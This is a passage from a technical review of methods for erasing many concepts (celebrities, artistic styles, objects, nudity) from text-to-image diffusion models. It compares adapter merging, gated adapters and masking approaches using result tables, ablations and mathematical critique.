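Here $W$ is the original matrix, $e_{ij}$ is an embedding from a prompt about target $i$, and $p_k$ is a preserved embedding. In a weighted sum of adapters, every adapter acts on every prompt, so the adapter for Bill Clinton could also change the output for Bill Murray. With this objective, the Clinton adapter affects the first sum only through prompts about Clinton, so its effect on Murray is left out, and the second sum pulls Murray's output back to its original value.

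In a made-up example, each celebrity's embedding has two components, one that all celebrities share and one of their own. Each component starts with a weight of 1, so every name has an output of 2. To bring one name's output to 0, its adapter lowers both weights by 1.

| | Original | Average of 2 adapters | Average of 100 adapters | MACE's merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for a target | 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0 |
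| Output for a preserved celebrity | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |

Averaging 100 adapters halves the output for both targets and preserved celebrities. MACE's merge can separate the two groups exactly, for instance by keeping the shared weight at 1 and lowering each target's own weight to −1. The equation does not determine the output for a celebrity who is neither a target nor on the preserved list.

Matching outputs also works outside unlearning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, describes a similar way of combining adapters that add new concepts to an image model.

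MACE's merge is still a least-squares fit to one matrix, so it has the same conflict as UCE. MACE may handle more targets because each adapter needs to change the model less. UCE moves a name's keys and values all the way to those of "a person", while a MACE adapter only has to weaken the attention to the name.

### The test on 100 celebrities

Lu and colleagues removed 1, 5, 10 and 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 in four runs, with the same 100 other celebrities as the preserved group each time. The single target was Melania Trump, with "a woman" as the substitute, and the longer lists used "a person". The prompts requested portraits, sketches, oil paintings, official photos and scenes at public events. With 100 targets, the prompts produced 2,500 pictures for each group. A face detector from GIPHY then identified the person in each picture.

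MACE had the best harmonic score with 100 targets. Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation removed so little that they scored well on retention. The two versions of ESD removed the targets but often produced pictures without a face.

Lu and colleagues also left out parts of MACE to see how much each contributed to removing 100 celebrities.

| Version | Residual accuracy (%) | Retention accuracy (%) | Harmonic score |
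|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48 | 93.88 | 6.79 |
| Clearing of other words only | 67.79 | 85.05 | 46.72 |
| Adapters merged by weighted sum, no late-step sampling | 0.08 | 32.16 | 48.66 |
| Adapters merged by MACE's method, no late-step sampling | 18.70 | 61.78 | 70.21 |
| Full MACE | 4.31 | 84.56 | 89.78 |

The second and third rows have nearly the same harmonic score for opposite reasons. Clearing the other words leaves two thirds of the targets recognisable. The weighted sum removes almost all of them, but the model also loses two thirds of its ability to draw the people it was supposed to keep.

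Replacing the weighted sum with MACE's merge nearly doubles retention, though more targets survive. Training mainly on late steps then improves both retention and erasure, and raises the harmonic score almost as much as the better merge did. So a good part of MACE's success comes from training adapters that do less damage. Lu and colleagues did not test the weighted sum with late-step sampling, so the 32.16% overstates the harm the weighted sum alone would do if the rest of the method were in place.

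Changing both keys and values in the adapters also matters. When Lu and colleagues trained only the value matrices for 50 steps, residual accuracy fell to 0.77%, but retention dropped to 38.65%. Stopping after one step raised retention to 82.37% but left 15.39% of targets recognisable. Training only the keys gave a similar balance, with a harmonic score of 83.77.

MACE's score of 89.78 is about seven points below the best possible score. The detector recognises only 93.88% of the preserved celebrities even before any edit, so a perfect removal with no side effects would score about 96.8. *Semantic Surgery* (2025), which presents a method without merged adapters, reports about 96.5 on the same test, so MACE's shortfall is not due to the test itself.

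In *SELECT* (2025), another team reports a similar result for MACE, with a harmonic score of 87.30 after removing 100 celebrities using "a person" as the substitute. Choosing a separate substitute for each celebrity made the removal more thorough but reduced retention somewhat, and the score fell slightly to 86.33. *Bi-Erasing* (2025) combines its own method with MACE and reports retention above 95% at every list length. That is higher than Lu and colleagues measured for the unedited model, so the two set-ups probably differ and the figures are hard to compare.

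A more serious problem with the retention figure is that the 100 preserved celebrities were also on the list of names that MACE protects. Lu and colleagues gave this list more weight as the number of targets grew, from 0.8 for one target to 20 for 100 targets. The test therefore shows how well MACE preserves celebrities the developer named, but not what happens to the many others Stable Diffusion can draw. UCE had the same 100 names to preserve, so the list alone doesn't explain MACE's lead over UCE.

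Lu and colleagues tested up to 100 targets and saw a clear decline in the harmonic score between 10 and 100. They warn that this could become a problem when removing thousands of concepts.

### Does merging work for styles and newer models?

Lu and colleagues evaluated artistic styles by computing the CLIP score on prompts that named an artist. Lower scores are better for the 100 removed artists, and higher scores are better for the 100 preserved artists.

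| Method | Removed artists | Preserved artists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 29.63 | 28.90 | −0.73 |
| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 | 4.39 |
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | −0.11 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 5.99 |

MACE removed the targets slightly less thoroughly than UCE, but it hardly affected the preserved artists. ESD-u removed the targets most thoroughly, but it damaged the preserved artists about as much as the targets.

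In this test, a lower CLIP score may be weak evidence of forgetting if the model couldn't imitate the artist in the first place. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, left styles out of their experiments because they found that Stable Diffusion v1.4 can't reliably imitate most of them. Apart from a few famous painters such as Van Gogh and Monet, the results depended heavily on the random starting noise and were usually poor. Lu and colleagues' list of artists to remove also includes the Brothers Grimm and the comics writer Chris Claremont, who are not known for a visual style.

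Plain averaging of adapters can damage styles that were not targeted for removal, even when only a few adapters are merged. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) merged six style adapters this way. Removal succeeded in 88.33% of cases, but accuracy on other styles dropped to 65.56%, while accuracy outside the style domain stayed at 98.80%. One would expect this pattern if averaging preserves whatever the style adapters have in common.

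MACE was built for models with separate cross-attention layers, which some newer image models don't have. In a single-stream model such as Z-Image, the same matrices process both text and images. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning these shared matrices, even in a single layer, turned the images into noise. It solved this by applying the adapters only to the text tokens.

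To remove several concepts, Jiang and colleagues average the adapters, giving each a weight of $1/N$. They warn that adding adapters at full strength often removes too much and damages the model's general knowledge. They also argue that their adapters interfere little because they are roughly perpendicular. If so, averaging would leave each removal at only $1/N$ of its strength, which should become a problem when there are many concepts to remove. They support merging with sample pictures but give no scores for a growing number of targets.

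MACE's merge can be adapted to other architectures. *Mosaic* (2026) does this for FLUX, a newer family of image models, and uses the result as a baseline for its own method.

### Grouping related concepts under a parent

Training a separate adapter for each concept doesn't account for how the concepts are related. Tu and colleagues point out that every celebrity is also a person, so removing enough celebrities from a model may also remove some of its ability to draw people in general. In their examples, pictures for the prompt "person" got visibly worse as more celebrities were removed.

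Their method, SuPLoRA, trains one adapter for each group of related targets. It clusters the targets by their similarity in CLIP, then uses a language model to name a parent concept for each cluster, such as "bird" for jays, macaws and bald eagles. The adapter learns to suppress attention to all the targets in its group, with the same kind of loss as MACE. Tu and colleagues add the ordinary diffusion loss for the parts of the picture outside the target's outline, which keeps training the model to remove noise there.

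SuPLoRA protects the parent concept by restricting what the adapter can respond to. For a text embedding $x$, a LoRA adapter adds $A(Bx)$ to the layer's output. The down-projection $B$ measures $x$ along a few directions, and the up-projection $A$ turns these measurements into a change in the output. Training normally adjusts both matrices, but SuPLoRA fixes $B$ in advance and trains only $A$.

Tu and colleagues take embeddings of descriptions of the parent, find their main directions with a singular value decomposition, and build $B$ from directions perpendicular to them. For any embedding $x$ that lies within the parent's main directions,

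$$Bx=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad A(Bx)=0$$

whatever values $A$ takes. Training can't change the output for "person" because the adapter doesn't respond to it. The embedding of "Adam Driver" has other components as well, and the adapter can act on those. If training could also adjust $B$, it might turn $B$ towards the parent, since suppressing "person" is an easy way to suppress 30 people at once.

Tu and colleagues derive the same result from gradients. If ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights by $\Delta W$, the same training step on $A$ alone changes them by

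$$\Delta W\,B^\top B .$$

Multiplying by $B^\top B$ keeps only the part of the update that lies in the directions of $B$.

This protection is exact only for the parent's main directions, and it applies to each adapter before the merge. SuPLoRA then merges its adapters much as MACE does, by fitting a single matrix to their outputs. The fitted matrix no longer has the restricted form, so the proof does not guarantee that the final model will leave "person" unchanged.

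The careful choice of $B$ also matters less than the theory might suggest. Tu and colleagues measured how well pictures of the parent concepts matched their prompts. The CLIP score was 25.19 with ordinary LoRA adapters, 26.08 with a random, frozen $B$, and 26.21 with SuPLoRA's specially chosen $B$. Most of the gain came from freezing $B$, plausibly because a few random directions in a 768-dimensional space are already almost perpendicular to the parent. The special choice helped other preserved concepts a little more, raising accuracy from 81.12% to 83.38% for celebrities and from 59.87% to 61.50% for objects.

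### A test with mixed targets

Tu and colleagues tested SuPLoRA on a more varied list than MACE's 100 celebrities. They removed 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four terms for explicit content from Stable Diffusion v1.4 together, then tested the model on 100 other celebrities and 100 other objects.

| Measure | MACE | SuPLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Target celebrities still recognised | 6.25% | 7.50% |
| Target objects still recognised | 9.17% | 4.17% |
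| Exposed body parts detected | 158 | 121 |
| Preserved celebrities recognised | 78.50% | 83.38% |
| Preserved objects recognised | 50.63% | 65.00% |
| FID on ordinary captions | 18.36 | 17.92 |
| CLIP score for parent concepts | 25.51 | 26.09 |

SuPLoRA did better than MACE on everything except the target celebrities, but both methods badly damaged the preserved objects. Before the edit, classifiers recognised 86.75% of the celebrities and 97.37% of the objects, counting targets and preserved concepts together. SuPLoRA therefore kept nearly all of the model's ability to draw other celebrities. The model lost about a third of its ability to draw other objects with SuPLoRA, and almost half with MACE.

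Smaller tests showed that removing people can also damage the objects a model is meant to keep. After MACE removed 10 objects, a classifier recognised 92.87% of the preserved objects. When MACE also removed 10 celebrities, that fell to 81.25%, while SuPLoRA's accuracy fell from 93.38% to 87.00%. With 20 celebrities and 20 objects removed, accuracy was 59.12% for MACE and 73.88% for SuPLoRA. Training the adapters separately doesn't prevent this, because the merge still has to fit both sets of removals into the same matrices.

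Tu and colleagues also removed SuPLoRA's components one after another. Preserved accuracy here covers both celebrities and objects.

| Version | Targets recognised | Preserved concepts recognised | Adapter size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SuPLoRA | 5.83% | 72.94% | 7.11 MB |
| Without grouping | 6.04% | 72.50% | 28.5 MB |
| Also without the special frozen $B$ | 5.40% | 67.81% | 28.5 MB |
| Also without the diffusion loss | 4.36% | 60.50% | 28.5 MB |

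Grouping made the adapters four times smaller but raised accuracy by only 0.44 points. Even that gain is uncertain, because the separate figures for celebrities and objects, 83.38% and 61.50%, average 72.44%, not the 72.94% in the table. The frozen $B$ added almost five points. The ordinary diffusion loss, which a developer could use without any hierarchy, added the most, at more than seven points.

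The smaller adapters are useful mainly during training, or if the developer keeps them for a later merge, because merged adapters add nothing to the model's size, however many there are. In the mixed test, total storage also fell by less than the adapter sizes suggest, from 198 MB for MACE to 154 MB for SuPLoRA.

How much grouping reduces the number of adapters depends on which concepts are being removed. All 30 celebrities shared the parent "person", and the explicit terms formed another group. The 30 objects, however, needed 14 groups. Eight of those contained a single object, such as the totem pole under "monument", the car mirror under "vehicle part" and the shoe shop under "building". SuPLoRA still needs a separate adapter for each of these eight objects.

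Very large groups may cause a different problem. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) argues that a fixed adapter for a broad, varied concept may average conflicting demands, and one adapter for thousands of people could do the same. Tu and colleagues tried splitting "person" by gender, occupation and skin colour, which raised the CLIP score for the parent concepts from 26.09 to 26.51. They did not report how the split affected the removal of the targets or the preservation of other celebrities. They acknowledge that SuPLoRA relies on targets sharing parent concepts, and that suppression may be less effective when the targets have little overlap.

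## Can adapters stay separate and act only when a prompt calls for them?

A merged model applies all its removals to every prompt. If a developer has removed 100 celebrities, even a picture of an empty street comes from the altered weights. The developer could instead leave the original weights unchanged, keep a separate adapter for each target, and switch on an adapter only when a prompt involves its target, so that inactive adapters can't damage the output.

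### An adapter with a gate

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, built a method of this kind called SPM, short for semi-permeable membrane. Each adapter has rank 1. It changes the output of a layer with weights $W$ and input $x$ to

$$y=Wx+(v_{\mathrm{reg}}^\top x)\,v_{\mathrm{sig}} .$$

The adapter shifts the output in the direction of the vector $v_{\mathrm{sig}}$, and $v_{\mathrm{reg}}^\top x$ sets the size of the shift. SPM puts such a pair of vectors in the linear and convolution layers of the image network, which adds about 0.05% to the model's size.

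Training uses two losses. The first pulls the predicted noise for the target $c$ towards

$$\epsilon(s)-\eta\,\big(\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(s)\big),$$

where $\epsilon(c)$ and $\epsilon(s)$ are the original model's predictions for the target and its substitute. With $\eta=0$ the model would simply draw the substitute. A larger $\eta$ pushes it past the substitute, further away from the target. By default the substitute is the empty prompt, so nobody has to choose one for each target.

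The second loss protects everything else. UCE and MACE work from a list of concepts to preserve, whereas SPM draws random points from the space of text embeddings and penalises any change in the model's output for them. It draws a point $e$ with probability proportional to

$$\left(1-|\cos(e,e_c)|\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $e_c$ is the target's embedding and $\alpha$ is normally 1. A distant concept with a cosine similarity of 0.1 is therefore three times as likely to come up as a neighbour with a similarity of 0.7. Lyu and colleagues chose this rule so that synonyms of the target would disappear along with it. But it also gives the least protection to the target's neighbours, which are most at risk.

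The gate comes in after training. For a prompt $p$, SPM multiplies the push of each adapter by

$$\gamma_c(p)=\max\!\left(s_c(p),\ \frac{|T(c)\cap T(p)|}{|T(c)|}\right).$$

Here $s_c(p)$ is the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the target's name, $T$ splits a text into tokens, and the fraction is the share of the target's tokens that appear in the prompt. Similarity alone would be too weak a signal. For a prompt about a swirling night sky "in the style of Van Gogh", the similarity to "Van Gogh" is only 0.46, but the prompt contains both tokens of the name, so the gate opens fully.

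### When names share a word

Suppose a model has an adapter for Bill Clinton, and a user asks for a portrait of Bill Murray. The prompt contains one of the two words in the target's name, so the fraction is 0.5 and the gate opens at least halfway. A prompt about a restaurant bill would have the same effect, because the fraction doesn't depend on what the words mean.

An open gate does no harm if $v_{\mathrm{reg}}^\top x$ is close to zero, which training with the second loss is supposed to ensure for everything but the target. In Lyu and colleagues' sample pictures, removing Mickey Mouse left ordinary mice largely intact, although the two share the word "mouse".

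With many adapters, small unwanted effects could add up, because the gate has no threshold below which it closes. Suppose a portrait prompt opens the gates of 100 celebrity adapters to 0.3 on average, and each adapter responds to that prompt at 5% of the strength it has for its own target. Each adapter then contributes 1.5% of a full removal. The total is about 15% if the adapters change the output in unrelated directions, and 150% if they all change it in the same direction.

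Lyu and colleagues tested how much the gate and the second loss contribute by removing Mickey. They used CLIP to check whether each picture made from a Mickey prompt was closer to "Mickey" or to the empty substitute. For Snoopy and for "legislator", an unrelated concept, they measured the distance (FID) between the edited model's pictures and the original model's.

| Version | Mickey pictures closer to the substitute | Change in Snoopy | Change in legislator |
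|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.5% | – | – |
| Neither protection | 78.9% | 103.5 | 60.6 |
| Second loss only | 35.1% | 50.3 | 27.3 |
| Gate only | 41.1% | 42.3 | 28.3 |
| Both | 13.5% | 31.3 | 10.7 |

Both protections work, and they work better together, but they also seem to weaken the removal. With both in place, CLIP still matched 86.5% of the pictures to Mickey. Lyu and colleagues argue from sample pictures that Mickey is gone anyway, and that the difference between the versions comes from other parts of the picture, such as the background. Still, the gate's effect is odd, because every test prompt for the target contains the word "Mickey", which should open the gate fully and leave the removal as strong as without a gate.

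The gate also needs adjusting by hand. Lyu and colleagues recommend doubling its value for artistic styles. They also doubled it for nudity and trained for 15,000 steps instead of 3,000. The edited model produced 85.3% fewer exposed body parts than the original on prompts that tend to elicit them. When they moved the nudity adapter to another model and left the gate at its normal strength, the adapter failed to clothe the characters in one of their examples.

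### From three cartoon characters to twenty

SPM's numerical test of removing several concepts covers at most three. Lyu and colleagues removed Snoopy, then Snoopy and Mickey, then Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob, and measured how much pictures of other concepts differed from the originals.

| Method | Pikachu after 1, 2 and 3 removals | Legislator after 1, 2 and 3 removals |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 18.6, 26.7, 33.2 | 7.4, 16.0, 20.7 |
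| Concept Ablation | 71.2, 105.4, 102.8 | 55.7, 56.2, 55.7 |
| ESD | 72.2, 114.3, 137.2 | 55.2, 64.7, 74.0 |
| Selective Amnesia | 43.0, 129.5, 167.8 | 47.4, 151.9, 185.3 |

SPM does far less damage than the three fine-tuning methods, and its FID on ordinary captions barely changed, from 13.24 to 13.26. But its effect on other concepts still grows with every adapter, and it nearly tripled for "legislator", which is unrelated to cartoons. SPM also doesn't clearly beat UCE, a one-step edit. Li and colleagues measured a distance of 29.2 for Pikachu after UCE removed the same three characters, though the comparison is rough because the two set-ups may differ.

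Lyu and colleagues also removed a longer list of up to 20 Disney characters, including Mickey, Minnie, Woody and Stitch. As the list grew, the model edited with ESD produced increasingly similar, empty pictures of other concepts, while SPM's pictures stayed recognisable. The paper shows only sample pictures for this test and gives no scores for how many of the 20 characters disappeared.

A separate adapter can be moved to another model. Lyu and colleagues trained adapters on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and plugged them into v1.5 and three popular community models derived from Stable Diffusion. Without further training, the adapters still removed their targets in the sample pictures. This works only between models whose layers have the same shape, because $v_{\mathrm{reg}}$ and $v_{\mathrm{sig}}$ have to fit those layers.

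Reusing an adapter across models saves a lot of time, because training takes 1.2 GPU hours per concept however many models use it. For 20 concepts on five models, with 60 prompts each, Lyu and colleagues calculate a total of 24.5 hours for SPM, 40 for Concept Ablation and 70 for ESD. But every installed adapter adds 0.15 seconds to a picture that otherwise takes three, so a picture takes six seconds with 20 adapters. If the time keeps growing at the same rate, a picture would take 18 seconds with 100 adapters and two and a half minutes with 1,000.

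### Taking a removal back

Keeping removals separate also makes them reversible, which is useful if, for example, a model's owner licenses an artist's style after removing it. If the removals came from one round of fine-tuning, there is no obvious way to undo just one.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models*, designed a method called SepME for this case. It gives each target its own change to the key and value matrices, and the owner removes a set of targets by adding up their changes. For the changes to be separable, the one for target $i$ must not affect the other targets. With $C_j$ for the embeddings of target $j$, one per row, and $C_\emptyset$ for those of the empty prompt, the condition is

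$$C_\emptyset\,\Delta_i=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad C_j\,\Delta_i=0\quad\text{for every } j\neq i .$$

SepME stacks these embeddings into one matrix, finds the directions perpendicular to all of them, and builds $\Delta_i$ as a combination of only those directions. Training adjusts the combination until the model's response to the target no longer correlates with the original response, then stops to avoid unnecessary damage.

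Zhao and colleagues used their method, SepME, to train three separate changes to a model, one each to remove the styles of Van Gogh, Cézanne and Picasso. When they applied only the Van Gogh and Picasso changes, a classifier recognised Cézanne's style in 100% of the pictures, compared with 68% when they added up separately trained changes from Concept Ablation. SepME was less reliable at removing styles than at restoring them. With all three changes applied, the classifier still recognised Van Gogh in 31% of pictures and Cézanne in 32%, though it never recognised Picasso.

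Three artists are too few to show whether this method scales, and the algebra suggests a limit on the number of targets. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 tokens, so ten prompts give 770 embeddings, which could fill all 768 dimensions and leave none for $\Delta_i$. But many of the padding tokens are probably nearly redundant, so the method should handle more than ten targets.

### Preparing for many targets but removing few

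SepME's changes act on every prompt once the owner has added them, whereas DyME selects which concepts to suppress for each prompt. Liu and colleagues distinguish the erasure scope, which is every concept a model is prepared to suppress, from the erasure subset, which is only those it has to suppress for a particular prompt. The scope might cover all Disney characters, but for "a photo of Mickey Mouse" the subset contains only Mickey.

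DyME trains one LoRA adapter for each concept to be removed and activates only the adapters for concepts the prompt names. A prompt that names one target activates one adapter, whether five others are stored or 500. If the prompt names no target, no adapter is active and the model is identical to the original.

Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of 100 everyday classes. They prepared each method to remove 5, 10, 15 or 20 classes, then tested removal on five of those classes, all sea or river mammals, with one per prompt. They measured retention on 50 other classes. SalUn, one of the methods compared, fine-tunes only the weights that matter most for the targets. The results below are averaged over the five mammals.

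| Method | Harmonic score, scope of 5 | Harmonic score, scope of 20 | Targets recognised, scope of 20 | Preserved classes recognised, scope of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 75.4 | 9.9 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 20.6 | 13.5 | 92.6% | 83.9% |
| SalUn | 80.0 | 20.6 | 3.2% | 11.5% |
| MACE | 84.4 | 25.4 | 3.1% | 14.7% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 42.4 | 38.1 | 74.2% | 80.0% |
| SPM | 86.3 | 65.5 | 47.6% | 90.1% |
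| DyME | 90.8 | 90.8 | 8.5% | 90.5% |

DyME's lead at a scope of 20 is large, but much of it follows from the design. Its 90.5% retention matches the unmodified model's exactly because no adapter acts on prompts about preserved classes. Liu and colleagues also report a single set of DyME results for all four scopes. The test shows that one adapter can remove one concept well and that the other methods get worse as the list of concepts grows. It doesn't measure whether a system can tell which adapter a prompt needs.

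SPM's result doesn't fit the worry about leaking gates. With 20 adapters, preserved classes were almost as recognisable as in the unmodified model, but the removals weakened, and nearly half the pictures still showed the target. Liu and colleagues count SPM among the static methods despite its gate, and don't explain why its adapters interfered with each other.

### Two penalties against interference

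Some prompts name several targets, and then several adapters have to act together. DyME runs the model once with each active adapter and averages the predictions. If $\epsilon_0$ is the original prediction and $\delta_i$ is the change that adapter $i$ makes, the result with $k$ active adapters is

$$\epsilon_0+\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\delta_i .$$

To limit interference, Liu and colleagues add two penalties to the training of the adapters. The first compares how two adapters change the output of a cross-attention layer on training prompts. With $\Delta O_i$ for the change that adapter $i$ causes, the penalty is

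$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\left[1-\cos(\Delta O_i,\Delta O_j)\right].$$

Training lowers this value by lowering the cosine. The value is lowest at a cosine of −1, where the two changes are opposite, not at 0, where they are perpendicular. This difference matters less with many adapters, because the average cosine between pairs of $N$ vectors can't fall below $-1/(N-1)$. For 20 adapters that limit is about −0.05, only slightly past perpendicular, though individual pairs can still overlap or oppose each other.

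The second penalty acts on the weights and doesn't depend on any prompts. It rests on a theorem about adapters that change only the value matrix and the output matrix of a cross-attention layer. Let $M_i$ be the combined effect of adapter $i$ on these two matrices, $X$ the text embeddings, and $A_i$ the attention map. Then $\Delta O_i=M_iXA_i$, and the overlap between two adapters is

$$\langle\Delta O_i,\Delta O_j\rangle=\operatorname{tr}\!\left(A_i^\top X^\top K X A_j\right),\qquad K=M_i^\top M_j .$$

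According to the theorem, this overlap is zero for all inputs if $K$ is skew-symmetric ($K^\top=-K$). This claim holds if the two attention maps are equal, because the same vectors then appear on both sides of $K$. For any vector $u$, $u^\top Ku=(u^\top Ku)^\top=-u^\top Ku$, so the value must be zero.

If the maps differ, the argument fails. A small counterexample is

$$M_i=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M_j=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad u=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad v=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

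Here $K=M_j$ is skew-symmetric, so the condition holds. But if the first adapter receives $u$ and the second receives $v$, both produce the change $(1,0)$, so the two changes overlap completely.

The two maps are equal in the first cross-attention layer because both runs of the model start from the same half-finished picture. Each adapter then alters the features that later layers work with, so the maps diverge. The condition may still be a reasonable approximation if the adapters make only small changes. But elsewhere Liu and colleagues describe adapters that also change the query and key matrices, which the theorem rules out.

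A stricter condition, $M_i^\top M_j=0$, would guarantee zero overlap even for different maps, but it would also limit the number of adapters. With DyME's rank of 8 for each of the two matrices, an adapter can use up to 16 output directions. The narrowest cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4 have 320 output directions, enough for only 20 adapters that use all 16.

There is also a problem with the sign. The September 2025 version of the paper gives the second penalty as

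$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\left\|\tfrac12\left(K+K^\top\right)\right\|_F^2 .$$

Training minimises the total loss, so the minus sign would make this norm as large as possible, but the theorem requires it to be zero. The sign is probably a misprint. If the training code has the same sign, the penalty favours large, overlapping adapters, and any benefit from the penalty needs a different explanation.

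The penalties helped in practice, whether or not the theory behind them is sound. Liu and colleagues put two targets in each prompt and counted a picture as a failure if a classifier recognised either of them. Without the penalties, 40% of the pictures failed. The first penalty alone reduced this to 8.5%, the second alone to 34.5%, and both together to 2%. It isn't obvious why the gain is so large, because averaging two adapters halves the strength of each, and making their changes perpendicular doesn't restore it.

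### Several targets in one picture

Liu and colleagues then raised the number of targets per prompt to as many as five, with prompts such as "a photo of the beaver, dolphin, and otter". To test retention, they named the same number of preserved classes in one prompt and required the classifier to find all of them in the image. DyME's harmonic score fell from 82 with two concepts to 40 with five.

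Nearly all of this apparent collapse is due to the unmodified model, Stable Diffusion v1.4, which has trouble drawing five animals or objects in one picture. The last column of the table gives the score that a perfect removal would get with the same retention as the unmodified model.

| Concepts per prompt | Retention, unmodified model and DyME | Pictures with a target left, no penalties | Pictures with a target left, DyME | DyME's score | Best possible score |
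|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.5% | 40.0% | 2.0% | 82.0 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 64.0% | 47.0% | 4.0% | 76.8 | 78.0 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 67.0% | 7.0% | 53.4 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 25.5% | 58.5% | 6.0% | 40.1 | 40.6 |

With five concepts, DyME scores half a point below the best possible score. The classifier finds Imagenette's ten classes together much more often. On that dataset, with five concepts per prompt, the unmodified model's retention is 83.5% and DyME scores 90.2.

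Broad concepts are a harder test. Liu and colleagues' benchmark, ErasureBench-H, sorts 300 characters into 73 series and 27 brands. Removing a brand means removing all its characters, up to 62 of them. For the largest third of brands, DyME's harmonic score was 13.

The unmodified model's retention is only 7.5% here, so even a perfect removal would score no more than 14. But this time DyME also failed at the removal itself. For the largest brands, 51% of its pictures still contained a character from the brand, compared with 24.5% for medium-sized brands and 6.5% for small ones. MACE reduced this to 4.5% for the largest brands, but it preserved almost nothing else. DyME averages its active adapters, so when 62 are active, each acts at only 1/62 of its strength, which is a likely reason for its failures.

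A fairer test of several targets would use only prompts that the unmodified model can handle. *Mosaic* introduces such a test for FLUX, called CoME-Bench. A language model writes prompts that combine two or three characters or objects, and FLUX draws each prompt three times. A prompt stays in the benchmark only if a vision-language model detects all its targets in all three pictures. About 28,000 prompts passed.

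*Mosaic*'s method avoids averaging by letting each adapter act at full strength in its own part of the picture. At every step, it runs the original model and a copy for each target with that target's adapter added. The Mario copy's prediction differs from the original model's mainly where Mario would appear, so the method uses the copy's prediction there and the original's elsewhere.

Even so, the method's removal success rate was only 55% for pairs of characters and 34% for a character with an object. MACE, adapted to FLUX, reached 29% and 21%. So removing two things from one picture is hard even when the model can easily draw both. The method also needs an extra run of the model for each target, so a picture with two targets takes about three times as much computation, or 2.2 times if the method acts only in the early steps. The method would probably work less well for artistic styles,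 which cover the whole picture, and *Mosaic* leaves them for future work.

### Who decides which adapters to use?

A method that activates adapters on demand needs a way to recognise the targets in a prompt. Liu and colleagues rely on the user to specify which targets to erase. Their test prompts name each target outright, but real prompts can misspell a name or describe a character without naming it.

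Missed targets and false alarms both do harm. In the test on sea and river mammals, 8.5% of DyME's pictures still showed the target, compared with 96.8% for the unmodified model. If a detector missed one target prompt in 20, DyME's figure would rise to about 13%. False alarms become more common as the scope grows. If each of 1,000 adapters had a 0.1% chance of switching on for a harmless prompt, and these errors were independent, 63% of harmless prompts would activate at least one adapter. A wide scope therefore does little harm only if detection is extremely accurate.

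*FADE* (2026), which removes concepts from video models, trains its gates on difficult near-misses to reduce errors. Usually one or two adapters switch on for a prompt that mentions a target, and none for a harmless prompt, but shared descriptive words can still trigger the wrong one. *Gaussian Core LoRA* uses one shared adapter for a broad concept instead of many separate ones. It models where prompts about the concept lie in the space of prompt features, switches the adapter on for prompts in that region, and adjusts its effect to each prompt.

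A second network can instead generate an adapter for each prompt, which removes the need to store adapters and choose among them. In *HyperErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on adapters that ESD had produced for 14 concepts, including nudity, artists and objects. If a prompt involves none of these concepts, the network should produce an adapter that does almost nothing.

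The generated adapters worked about as well as the ones they imitate. On prompts that tend to elicit nudity, a detector found 359 exposed body parts with the generated adapters, compared with 357 for an ESD model trained on nudity alone and 621 for the unmodified model. For objects, 3.9% of targets remained with the generated adapters, compared with 3.6% with the ones they imitate. Training ESD on all 14 concepts together reduced the body part count further, to 204, but worsened the FID from 17.8 to 22.6. The generated adapters had an FID of 17.0.

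Concepts can still conflict inside the second network. When Sun and colleagues trained it on the 14 concepts one after another, starting with nudity, the later training undid the nudity removal. The detector then found 666 exposed body parts, more than in the unmodified model's pictures. New removal requests would therefore require retraining on the whole list or somehow protecting earlier removals.

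All these methods leave every target in the base model, so they have the same weakness as screening and steering. As Zhao and colleagues point out, anyone who has the weights can easily remove a plug-in. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the adapters in place, but it could also refuse prompts that name a target. Unlike a refusal, an adapter still gives the user the rest of the picture. For a model that anyone can download, the developer would have to merge the adapters into the weights, which brings back the interference, or add a module that the model can't work without.

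## Can masks keep each removal to its own weights?

Removing a concept by changing the model's weights leaves no plug-in to take out, but a later removal can still undo it. In sequential removal, each round of training starts from the previous round's weights, and its loss often covers only the newest target. In that case, nothing stops the training from changing what the model draws for earlier targets.

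Masks are one way to limit this damage. A mask determines which weights training may change or which to switch off. If each concept depended on its own small set of weights, a developer could edit one set without changing the others.

### How a later removal disturbs an earlier one

In the earlier illustration with two weights, removing the target $e_1=(1,0)$ changed the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(0,1)$. Suppose we then have to remove $e_2=(0.6,0.8)$, whose output is now 0.8. The smallest weight change that brings this output to 0 gives $W=(-0.48,\,0.36)$. This change also moves the output for the first target from 0 to −0.48 and lowers the output for the preserved concept $(0,1)$ from 1 to 0.36.

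In a real model, a shift like this might bring the first target back. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, blended the weights from before and after a removal in different proportions. For many concepts, the target looked the same across a wide range of blends and then abruptly disappeared. A later edit that pushed the weights back across such a threshold could restore the whole target at once.

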